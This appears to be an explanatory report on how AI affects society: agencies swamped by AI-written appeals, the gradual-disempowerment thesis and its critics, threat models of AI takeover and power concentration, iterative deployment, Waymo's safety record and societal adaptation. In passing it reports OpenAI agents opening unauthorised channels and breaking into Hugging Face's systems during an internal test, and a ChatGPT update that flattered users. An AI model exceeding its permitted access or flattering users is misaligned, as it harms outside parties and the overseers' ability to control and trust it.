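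If the agency could save 34% on all its work, it could handle about 1,500 letters a week, well above 1,100. Federal courts would need a smaller saving to keep up with their cases, because civil filings of all kinds in 2025 were only 14% above their earlier average. But 34% was the best result, for one kind of task, and the law often requires a person to decide.

Using AI to reject letters is riskier than using it to help people read them. Suppose 300 of the 1,100 letters are hopeless, and a filter removes 90% of those along with 5% of the good ones. The remaining 790 are manageable, but each week 40 people with good cases have their letters rejected. Filtering out AI-written letters would be even worse. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) suggests that AI text may become easy to detect, but the curl project found that good submissions use AI too.

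### The people whom effort kept out

People also went unheard under the old system, but this was less visible because they never wrote. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, in *Law & Inequality*, observes that templates and AI can determine whether a court considers a complaint at all when the person filing it has no lawyer. The article draws on work at a firm that defends such cases. Shah and Levy found little change in the quality of these lawsuits. If the proportion with merit stayed the same while the number nearly doubled, nearly twice as many people with good claims now reach court.

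People without lawyers still very rarely win in court, Levy told MLex (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*). Georgetown Law reads the same data more hopefully, because these litigants now lose somewhat less often and settle somewhat more. Either way, a fall in submissions is a poor measure of success for an institution that exists to hear people, but a backlog also harms people with good claims, since they wait in the same queue.

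Fees and compulsory appointments would shorten the queue quickly. With a £50 fee, an appeal worth £10 would no longer be worth filing, but one worth £80 still would. The main objection to fees is that some tenants couldn't pay even when their appeal was worth filing, and Schmitz and colleagues warn that such barriers fall hardest on poor and vulnerable people. Stenberg rejected a fee for reporting flaws in curl partly because it would deter some people who had found real ones.

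### Asking the public in other ways

Public consultations are easier to redesign than appeals, because an agency can find out what people think without accepting unlimited letters. It can ask people to vote on short statements and then look for proposals that opposing groups both support. It can also pick participants at random, which makes it much harder for a campaign to fill the consultation with its supporters.

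Taiwan used AI in a public consultation in 2024, when fake advertisements using public figures' faces were spreading on social media. 447 randomly chosen citizens met in 44 online rooms, and AI combined their proposals the same day. They favoured making platforms liable for such advertisements. Parliament passed a law with support from several parties, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that the advertisements fell by 94% within a year. The law probably worked, but other ways of consulting people might also have produced it.

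Random selection can't replace an appeal, because a tenant facing eviction needs an answer about their own case. For appeals, Schmitz and colleagues recommend checking applicants' identities and limiting how many requests each can make. Forms with fixed questions would also make appeals quicker to read, and an agency that already holds the tenant's records could fill in much of the form. These changes can take years, but an agency that already takes payments can introduce a fee almost at once. An agency that waits until its queue is growing will therefore probably choose a fee.

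## How automation could weaken human influence even if AI is aligned

Even a government agency that can't keep up with its letters has reasons to care about the people who write them. Their taxes pay for it, some of them work for it, and together they can vote out the government it serves. If AI did most of the work in an economy, the agency would depend less on their taxes and labor, and their votes might matter less too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could then lose their influence over society for good, even if no AI system sought power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that this "gradual" process might take only a few years.

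### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." A government that starves its workers, for example, soon loses the taxes they pay.

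The next premise is that AI removes the government's need for human workers. Suppose a government is considering a law so unpopular that a tenth of all workers would stop working in protest. If taxes on work supply 80% of its revenue, it would lose 8% of its income. If they supply 5%, it would lose only 0.5%. The protesters are just as angry in both cases, but in the second the government can ignore them and lose little revenue.

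Competition then puts anyone who holds back at a disadvantage. 80,000 Hours' summary of the problem, *Gradual disempowerment*, describes a hypothetical company board that overrules its AI and sees the share price fall sharply, because the AI had the better strategy. The first companies to hand over decisions do well, so their rivals copy them. AI may also follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. For example, a media company that profits from compulsive viewing could use AI to make programmes that are harder to switch off.

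The economy, the state and culture also influence one another. People might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Competition between societies used to limit how harmful a culture could become, because a society whose beliefs kept its members from working or got them killed would lose out to others. That limit disappears if machines do the work.

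Finally, the loss of influence may be irreversible, because people would need that influence to get it back. For example, workers can't achieve anything by striking if nobody needs their labor, and staff who have lost their skills can't easily take over from the machines.

### How far oil states support the argument

Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state with one funded by income from natural resources. A government that sells oil needs little tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to give them a say. The same could happen with a government funded by taxes from AI companies.

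Political scientists have tested the claim about oil. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) instead followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing resource income did not generally make a country more autocratic. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) replied that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of income that had largely gone to foreign companies.

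If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who collects the income from AI. Private companies would receive most of it first, and a government would have to tax it. The government might come to depend on a few companies instead of on its citizens, which would weaken the citizens' position but leave the government less free than an oil state.

Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so resource income doesn't always destroy accountability. But Norway needs Norwegian nurses, soldiers and taxpayers, and a fully automated state would not. The Gulf monarchies also need loyal soldiers and officials, as well as millions of foreign workers. AI could replace many of these people, so comparing automated states to oil states may understate the danger. On the other hand, citizens of Qatar have a high standard of living despite having little say over their government, which suggests that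 people can lose influence without becoming poor.

Mowshowitz accepts the wider thesis but doubts that the link between tax and representation matters much. In his view, rulers respond to people mainly because people can rebel or refuse to work. Overall, the oil states make it plausible that outside income weakens accountability where it is already fragile, but they are much weaker evidence that an established democracy would lose it.

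### Why obedient AI would not stop the process

Suppose every AI system does exactly what its user wants. A shopkeeper tells an agent to cut costs, and it recommends replacing the staff. A rival's agent gives the same honest advice. Both shopkeepers are right to follow it, since customers will go to the cheaper shop, but each such decision reduces the number of people whose work anyone needs. The agents did what their users wanted, so this risk is alignment-independent under the two-way test.

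One proposed solution is to give everyone an AI representative. Jan Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that this would not be enough, because agents serving people who want different things may struggle to coordinate, while a company's agents can all pursue one goal.

Suppose 1,000 tenants each face a £100 rent increase. They could probably defeat it if they all gave £10 to a campaign. But one more donation raises the chance of success by only one percentage point, so it is worth £1 to the tenant who pays £10. If a tenant asked an honest AI adviser whether they would gain by donating, it would say no. If every tenant follows that advice, they all pay the higher rent.

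AI could also make such problems easier to solve. The advisers could quickly arrange a deal in which nobody pays unless 600 others do, making it much safer to join. One of the paper's authors considers it an open question whether collective problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. For example, AI diplomats might end an arms race or invent cleverer threats that prevent a settlement.

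Kulveit concludes that people would also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens. This is reasonable, but his own argument implies that citizens will find it harder to get such a state as their work loses value, so they would have to secure it early.

### Would aligned advisers prevent it?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks people with wise, aligned AI advisers would ask how a change in government or company structure would affect them, and reject it if they would lose power. Shareholders, board members and politicians wouldn't need to be public-spirited to do this, because they all have selfish reasons to stay in charge. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, adds in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so the dozens of people who control them could use truthful AI to see the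 danger and coordinate to avoid it.

Davidson also expects cooperation to be stable because these rivals will deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two countries each get 3 points a year if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If one country breaks the agreement and its rival then races forever, the country that broke it gains 2 points this year but loses 2 in every later year. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if each country values next year's points at least half as much as this year's. But if one year's lead could decide the contest permanently, the rival would have no later chance to punish the cheating.

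The paper gives several replies. Leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones. They also serve the institutions they head, so a chief executive may put the company's growth first. Even well-informed leaders might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. And rivals who agree they should cooperate can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

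Davidson himself suggests that the advisers could also fail if people choose AI that plays down the long-term danger and dismiss those who use more truthful systems. This seems plausible, since early users of the flattering ChatGPT update liked it.

Part of the disagreement is about how much a group loses by keeping people in charge. Greenblatt expects a one-time loss, mainly the time needed to make the AI trustworthy. Defenders of the thesis expect a lasting disadvantage. For two hypothetical groups that start with equal resources, the table shows the share of their combined resources held by the one that keeps people in charge.

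| Cost of keeping people in charge | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single loss of 10% at the start | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Growth of 20% a year while the rival grows at 25% | 31% | 11% | 2% |

Which row is more realistic depends on what "in charge" means. If people approve every decision, they will slow the work down for as long as they do it. If they instead let the AI run everything but keep the right to the profits and the power to dismiss it, the lasting disadvantage could be very small.

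### Ownership and votes

People who no longer earn wages could still live on what they own. Davidson considers three possibilities. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, competition from ever more copies may push their pay down to their running costs, so they can't save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax them and give the money to people. People would then also control most of the spending on culture, and could refuse to pay for anything that harmed them.

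The economist Tyler Cowen makes a related objection, which Mowshowitz quotes. Cowen expects many people to own AI, and doubts that AI systems in rival countries would collude against humanity. Mowshowitz replies that the thesis doesn't require collusion, and that people will give up control of their AI because systems that act freely will achieve more.

Davidson has the stronger argument about competition. An owner can let an AI make every business decision and still keep the profits, so competition gives people a reason to hand over decisions but no obvious reason to hand over ownership. Davidson even thinks that withholding control from an aligned AI that made better decisions than people could be a grave mistake.

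However, ownership is only as secure as the courts and police that enforce it. One of the paper's authors compares future people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some have faithful human representatives, and a few own shares. But the city's government and companies keep raising the land's price and taxes until the monkeys have to sell, and then they run out of money for rent. Taxing AI may also be hard, because a system could disguise its consumption as a business expense.

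Even so, keeping everyone alive might be cheap. Greenblatt estimates that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of the world's output, a share that would shrink as AI made the world richer. Critics answer that people want far more than food. Keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would take most of today's output, though that share would also shrink in a much larger economy.

People can vote without having a job, and pensioners have a lot of political influence in many democracies. But the state still needs the workers around them, many of whom expect to become pensioners themselves. In a fully automated economy, nobody would have that protection. Duvenaud expects many people living on a basic income to become full-time activists, because persuading the government to give them more would be their only way to get ahead.

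### Does everyone lose power, or almost everyone?

If AI helps bring about a loss of human power that nobody wants, perhaps it was not aligned. Greenblatt accepts a version of this objection and agrees that the problem would largely disappear with *corrigible* AI, which accepts correction and acts as an extension of its user. Davidson likewise finds the thesis most convincing when the AI is somewhat misaligned, for example because it isn't fully truthful or pursues an easily measured substitute for what people want.

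However, a bad outcome doesn't prove misalignment in the narrow sense. If satellite navigation sends every driver down the same fast road, it causes a traffic jam that none of them wanted, even though each device did what its owner asked. The objection is stronger if the alignment target includes the user's long-term interests. But then somebody must choose that target, and customers must prefer it to one that gives them what they want today. Another reply is that people may face bad choices, in which whoever plans for the distant future loses to someone who doesn't.

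Davidson's other criticism is harder to answer. He argues that if alignment succeeds, a few people will probably keep power while most lose it. He guesses that *all* humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. His reason is that aligned advisers and ownership of capital protect people who already have power much better than they protect everyone else.

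Automation could concentrate power without a coup. Owners of AI companies would get richer as wages disappeared, and officials would need the public's help less. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, tax collectors and clerks who could refuse an order. Obedient machines would remove that check, so a model that perfectly follows its user's instructions could make this risk worse. An alignment target that forbids helping anyone seize power would block some of the most obvious abuses, but it would do little to stop a small group from lawfully acquiring almost everything through the market.

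### Several harms at once

Disempowerment could happen alongside other harms from AI. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) considers whether several AI harms, each survivable alone, could combine into a catastrophe. His examples include cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment and growing inequality. He assumes that no single group dominates the world at the start, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has unlimited ambitions.

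Bales describes four ways one harm could make society worse at dealing with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which weakens the state. Emergencies use up staff and money, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people can protect themselves from many of the effects, so they have less reason to fix the causes. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

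A simple calculation shows why such interactions matter. Suppose a first harm causes further harm equal to a fraction *f* of itself, which in turn causes more in the same proportion. The total is then

total harm = first harm ÷ (1 − f)

If *f* is 0.5, the total harm is twice the first harm. It is five times the first harm if *f* is 0.8, and twenty times if *f* is 0.95. If *f* is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something changes.

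From there, Bales sees three routes to an existential catastrophe, by which he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Power could become permanently concentrated in a few hands. Competing AI systems could come to run society, serving narrow interests or pursuing targets such as economic output at the expense of human well-being. Or an AI that would have failed to take over a healthy society could succeed in one that was already in crisis. Some of these outcomes, such as a permanent dictatorship, would not have to involve mass death.

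Harm can also provoke a response that limits it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that theories of gradual catastrophe neglect this. Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar theory, include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it. People may protest, organise and change how they use a technology long before it has displaced them. In the formula, a response that cut *f* from 0.8 to 0.5 would reduce the total harm from five times the original harm to two times. But Jedlička says resistance could itself cause serious conflict, even before very advanced AI arrives.

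Nobody has measured *f* for AI harms, and it would probably differ between countries. Bales says he has shown only that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to study, not that it is likely. He also sets aside ways in which AI might help, such as by improving defences against cyberattacks. 80,000 Hours is also very uncertain about how likely gradual disempowerment is. There is good reason to expect AI harms to interact, but the further claim that they could cause a permanent, worldwide catastrophe rests only on argument.

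### What job figures can show

If the thesis is right, demand for human work should eventually fall. One way to check is to compare the number of jobs today with the number expected from an earlier trend.

The result depends heavily on which trend researchers choose. If an industry with 50 million jobs were expected to grow by 1% a year, it would be projected to have about 53.6 million after seven years. At 0.6%, the projection would be 52.1 million, so a small change in the assumption could create or remove a gap of 1.5 million jobs. American employers also hired heavily after the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, so hiring would probably have slowed even without AI.

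Evidence on young workers is more closely tied to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to compare occupations with more and less exposure to AI. In the first version of the paper, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. The 13% estimate adjusts for changes affecting whole companies, so struggling employers alone don't explain it. Companies may still have cut junior jobs for other reasons, such as the end of a boom in technology hiring.

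*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. It found almost no average effect on earnings or hours, ruling out effects larger than 1%. The Danish and American results are compatible, because an average over all workers can hide a fall among new recruits. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's, and the Danish data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks reliably.

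Employment can also stay high for a while after AI takes over much of the work, because cheaper services attract more customers. Suppose a call centre has 100 staff and AI takes over half of the work on each call. If the number of calls stays the same, the centre needs 50 people. If lower prices double the number of calls, it still needs 100. But if AI later handles every call from start to finish, the centre needs no staff, however many calls come in. Employment could therefore stay high until shortly before it collapsed, so a growing industry is weak evidence against the thesis.

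Falling employment would be weak evidence that humans are losing influence, because people can lose jobs without losing influence. In what are now rich countries, most workers were once farmers. Machines took over nearly all of the farm work, and the farmers' descendants found other jobs and gained more political rights. Employment figures also wouldn't show the loss of influence when an official keeps their job but signs whatever an AI recommends.

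Researchers could measure human influence more directly by tracking how much of a government's revenue comes from taxes on work, how often organisations overrule their AI, and whether strikes still win concessions. These measures would not show whether people could take back control, but an agency could test that on a small scale by switching off its AI for a week and seeing whether the staff can still do the work.

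## Whether wide use makes society safer or harder to protect

Wide use of AI reveals faults and lets people adapt to them, but it also creates dependence, which makes a bad choice hard to reverse. For example, an agency that switches off its AI for a week may discover that its staff can no longer do the work. Only years of use could have revealed this problem, but by then the agency has to hire and train new clerks, which it could have avoided by keeping the old ones.

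### Learning by releasing models

OpenAI's policy of *iterative deployment* is to release gradually more capable models and use the experience with each to make the next one safer. OpenAI says in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition also gives people and governments time to adapt and make rules while the stakes are fairly low.

OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive suddenly, and that it at first withheld its early model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. If each system resembles the last, the best way to prepare for the next one is to gain experience with the current one.

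Real use is especially good at revealing rare faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million conversations, a developer needs about three million conversations. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each hold ten a week, that takes less than three minutes. A trial with 100,000 such users would take three weeks, but it would produce about three failures in total, compared with 12,000 a week across all users. Finding most faults therefore takes some real use, but far less than a worldwide release. The exceptions are harms that wide use itself causes, such as the flood of letters to public agencies, and these are hard to reverse by the time they appear.

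Someone also has to notice the fault. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal security test. According to *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026), the agents had first opened unauthorised channels in May, but OpenAI did not detect this until mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach.

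Even an obvious harm may continue if the people who could stop it profit from the technology while others get hurt. Torreggiani and colleagues cite steam-age factory owners, who argued that rapid innovation made safety rules obsolete. Deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s, even though the danger was obvious.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objects to the standard of proof he sees in the company's account. He thinks it favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That standard would work badly for harms that build up over years. OpenAI does accept that lessons from earlier models may not apply to later ones, and it says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might limit the model to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed.

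### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of dependence in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know which changes it needs. By the time its harms are clear, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, cities could easily have kept cars out of their centres, but few people had a reason to. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can still alter later and keeping alternatives available, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem.

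A rough formula shows when learning by use is worth the risk:

expected loss = chance of a hidden fault × (harm per month × months until someone notices + cost of reversing)

Suppose a filter for incoming post would save an agency £100,000 a month but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that does £200,000 of harm a month. If staff would notice the fault after a month and could reverse the decision for £50,000, the expected loss is £25,000. Six more months of testing would cost £600,000 in lost savings, so the agency should deploy it now.

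Now suppose the agency would take five years to notice the fault and would then have to spend £5 million on new staff. The expected loss is £1.7 million. Six months of testing would be worthwhile only if the tests had at least a 35% chance of finding the fault, and short tests often miss slow harms. A better option, based on Collingridge's advice, would be to keep a few clerks to reread a random sample of letters. The agency might then notice the fault within six months and reverse the decision for £500,000, which would reduce the expected loss to £170,000 without any delay.

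Discovering a fault late is also worse when use is growing. If the number of users doubles every six months, a fault that appears after a week affects about 3% more people than it would have at launch, and one that appears after two years affects sixteen times as many.

| Harm | When people notice | Cost of undoing it | What this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update makes a chatbot flatter its users | Within days | Low, by restoring the old version | Release and learn |
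| An agent pays the wrong suppliers | Within weeks | Moderate, if each payment has a cap | Release with limits |
| Pupils don't learn to solve problems alone | In a later exam without AI | High | Trials in a few schools first |
| An agency loses the staff who could replace its AI | When the AI fails | High | Slow expansion, with some staff kept |
| Criminals use a model to spread a deadly disease | After people fall ill | Nobody can undo it | Waiting for safeguards |

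The formula stops being useful in the last row because no sum of money can reverse the harm. Experience with milder incidents may help people prepare, but a developer can't plan to learn from the disaster itself.

### AI as a normal technology

How quickly dependence builds up depends on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into everyday use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's diffusion to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

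They divide the process into four stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as language models. *Innovation* turns these into products. *Adoption* is the decision to use a product. The last stage is *diffusion* in a narrower sense, in which organisations, laws and habits adapt to the technology. This is much the same as social integration.

Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) gives the electrification of factories as an example. Owners first replaced their central steam engine with an electric one and gained little. They gained much more when they rearranged the whole factory, since electricity could carry power to wherever a machine needed it. The change took about 40 years, partly because it also required new ways to train and hire workers.

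The later stages also limit the earlier ones. Engineers could not perfect self-driving cars in a laboratory because they needed to drive on real roads to find out what to fix. *Lab vs. Life* traces Waymo's development back 20 years.

If this is right, society has time to correct mistakes. A bank that takes ten years to hand its lending decisions to AI has ten years to find the faults, and it can keep its loan officers during that time. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. They conclude that people should worry less about the speed of invention and concentrate on deployment.

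### How the theory compares with events

Whether AI is spreading quickly depends on the measure. ChatGPT's user numbers suggest that it is, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to a product is not diffusion. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* report that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but that it is used for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. That is 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. These figures predate the personal agents of autumn 2026, so current use at work may be much higher. In November 2026, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel still called adoption "totally normal" in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, because most people adopt a tool slowly, after others have shown them that it is useful.

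One of their examples also shows how a limit on the speed of adoption can disappear. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to switch to thinking automatically, without users having to learn anything. A supplier can spread the use of agents in the same way by turning them on by default, although it can't reorganise its customers' workplaces.

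The price of AI is also falling fast. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimates that the price of a given level of intelligence falls about 40-fold a year, while Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates about 13-fold. Even at Epoch's rate, a job that costs £1,000 today would cost £77 in a year and £6 in two. Lower prices help a fraudster, who doesn't need anyone's approval, far more than a hospital that is waiting for legal approval.

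Kapoor and Narayanan accept that people can misuse AI before it is widely adopted. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they explain that slow diffusion supports their forecast about jobs, while the danger of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts the forecast but thinks AI's dangers could justify banning the sale of some models. Slow diffusion could even help attackers. If criminals adopt a new tool in a week and a hospital takes three years to adopt the matching defence, the hospital is exposed for almost three years.

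Narayanan's team measured the reliability of AI agents built on models released over about two years, including whether an agent gives the same result each time and whether its mistakes can be undone. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability improved by only 5 to 10 percentage points. An agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks is easy to use safely, because its owner can give it only those tasks. An agent that fails unpredictably 30% of the time has the same accuracy but is harder to use safely. Narayanan expects poor reliability to slow automation, but this will happen only where customers notice the failures and respond, and millions of people have already signed up for Meta's agent.

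The Hugging Face incident is harder to reconcile with the claim that risks arise only at deployment. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents took part while the company was testing them internally. No customer had adopted them, so slow diffusion could not have limited the damage. If the test itself counts as a deployment, the advice to worry less about development is much weaker.

In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan says the theory applies only if there is no sharp break, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He also says that the slowest stage, reorganising work, has hardly begun even in software engineering. The evidence so far gives reason to expect that courts, banks and hospitals will come to depend on AI gradually, but much less reason to expect few attacks, or few accidents inside AI companies.

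### What Waymo learned on the road

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, is an example of learning in stages. It grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Phoenix had the most, with 92 million, and Atlanta the fewest, with under 9 million.

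Waymo calculates that over 270 million miles, its cars were in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 such crashes instead of 1,026. Its cars were also in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but that figure is based on only about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. The record is still too short for a useful comparison of deaths, because American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles, or only three or four over that distance.

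The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has independently checked part of this record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counted 64 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles. That was 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). But the average hides a worse result in Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

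These results also apply only to the conditions in which Waymo gathered them. Quartz (2026) notes that its cars drive on urban roads it has already mapped. Waymo compares them with human drivers on surface streets, not freeways. On November 11, 2026, California barred the cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026).

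The freeway ban shows that safety in one setting is weak evidence of safety in another, though it doesn't refute the earlier results. It also shows staged learning working well. The state acted on near misses, before anyone was injured, and could withdraw one permission while the cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Passengers lost little, because they could still take another car.

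Keeping the cars off the road entirely would also have had drawbacks. If Waymo's estimate is right, hundreds more crashes would have injured people, and nobody would have collected the evidence. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives resistance to self-driving cars as an example of protecting the status quo for its own sake.

### Why chatbots are harder to learn from

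A regulator can allow Waymo in one city but not another, whereas a chatbot reaches people in most countries on the day of its release, and they use it for homework, legal appeals and medical questions all at once. Its developer can limit the number of users, but even a small group will use it for thousands of different kinds of task. Good results on one kind of task are little evidence of how it will do on another, as happened with self-driving cars on freeways.

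Crashes are also easy to count. They happen at a definite time and place, American rules require companies to report them, and their rate can be compared with that of human drivers. When a chatbot gives a pupil too much help, nobody files a report, the harm may appear only in an exam months later, and nobody knows how much the pupil would have learned without AI. A user who believes a flattering falsehood may even give the conversation a positive rating.

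Narayanan argues that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being automated, and being trusted with high stakes. Waymo's cars are automated and people trust them with their lives, but they only drive. The shopkeeper's agent would need all three properties, because it pays bills, writes to customers and negotiates with suppliers.

A shopkeeper could start by letting an AI agent pay only three known suppliers, with a cap on each payment. This would limit what the agent can do and let the shopkeeper count its errors and compare them with those in last year's bookkeeping. If the agent did well, the shopkeeper could add a fourth supplier, and later another kind of task. But a developer that had to do this for every task would need a very long time, and its competitors might not wait.

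### Adapting society to the models that exist

The two-way test covers changes to the model or its rollout, but people can also leave both alone and change the society around them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines *adaptation* as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. Flood defences are a similar response to climate change, since they reduce the damage without reducing emissions.

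They give three reasons not to rely only on restricting models. First, training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so more people can do it. The computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million at least, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Second, people who have a model's parameters can cheaply remove its safeguards. Third, restrictions block good uses, such as a student's questions about viruses, along with bad ones.

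Bernardi and colleagues classify adaptation by when it interrupts a harm. Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for example by hiding the names and addresses of staff. *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by training staff and letting very few of them open sensitive files. *Remedy* limits the damage after an attempt succeeds. Bernardi and colleagues suggest, for example, keeping some false documents on the company's servers so that thieves can't tell which ones to trust.

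Modest measures at each point can add up, because

expected damage = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

If each of the three factors falls by 30%, expected damage falls by about two-thirds. Attackers will adapt, so a company can't assume the reduction will last.

Adaptation is therefore a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out, measure whether it worked, and start again. Bernardi and colleagues call a society *resilient* if it can do this well. More broadly, resilience is society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm done with or by AI. They warn that the cycle may be too slow. Societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, which are much easier to trace than those of AI. Some harms may also become permanent if nobody stops them early.

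### What people have built since

Defensive use of AI is furthest along in cybersecurity. Two American research agencies funded the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build AI that finds and repairs software flaws. They did so before attackers had such tools. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations a powerful model to look for flaws in their own systems, and OpenAI gives grants for cyber defence. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the two companies' programmes important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies often have nobody to do the work.

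They are hopeful about cyber defence because it has recovered from similar shocks. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down leading shopping sites. Companies responded with better browsers, faster fixes and rewards for people who reported flaws. For years, freely available programs have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and these programs have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. But a software company can fix millions of computers with one update, while a court short of judges or a school that has to change its exams can't adapt so quickly.

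In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan founded a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), to study how institutions can adapt. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this neglect to politics. A president can restrict AI companies with a single order, whereas resilience requires legislators to provide money and many separate organisations to spend it well. They admit that the American government is bad at this.

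That admission weakens their case for relying on resilience instead of restrictions, because public safety would then depend on work they expect governments to do poorly. But they also doubt restrictions can gain more than a few months, because models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Those months are much more valuable to a power company that uses them to repair its software than to a small hospital that has no one to make the repairs.

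## How developers decide who gets access to a model

A developer can give a power company a few months' head start over criminals by letting it use a new model first. Who gets access also affects how much the developer learns from the model's use, and whether the developer can still step in when something goes wrong.

### Five levels of access

A developer can keep a model for its own staff (*internal deployment*), offer it to selected partners, sell access through an interface with safeguards, or open it to everyone, often for free. In each case, the model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users only send requests and receive answers. The developer can instead publish the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run a copy.

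| Access | Who can monitor use | Who can restrict use | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer, and any outsiders it lets in | The developer | Yes |
| Selected partners | The developer, and partly the partners | The developer, which approves each partner | Yes, with few customers to warn |
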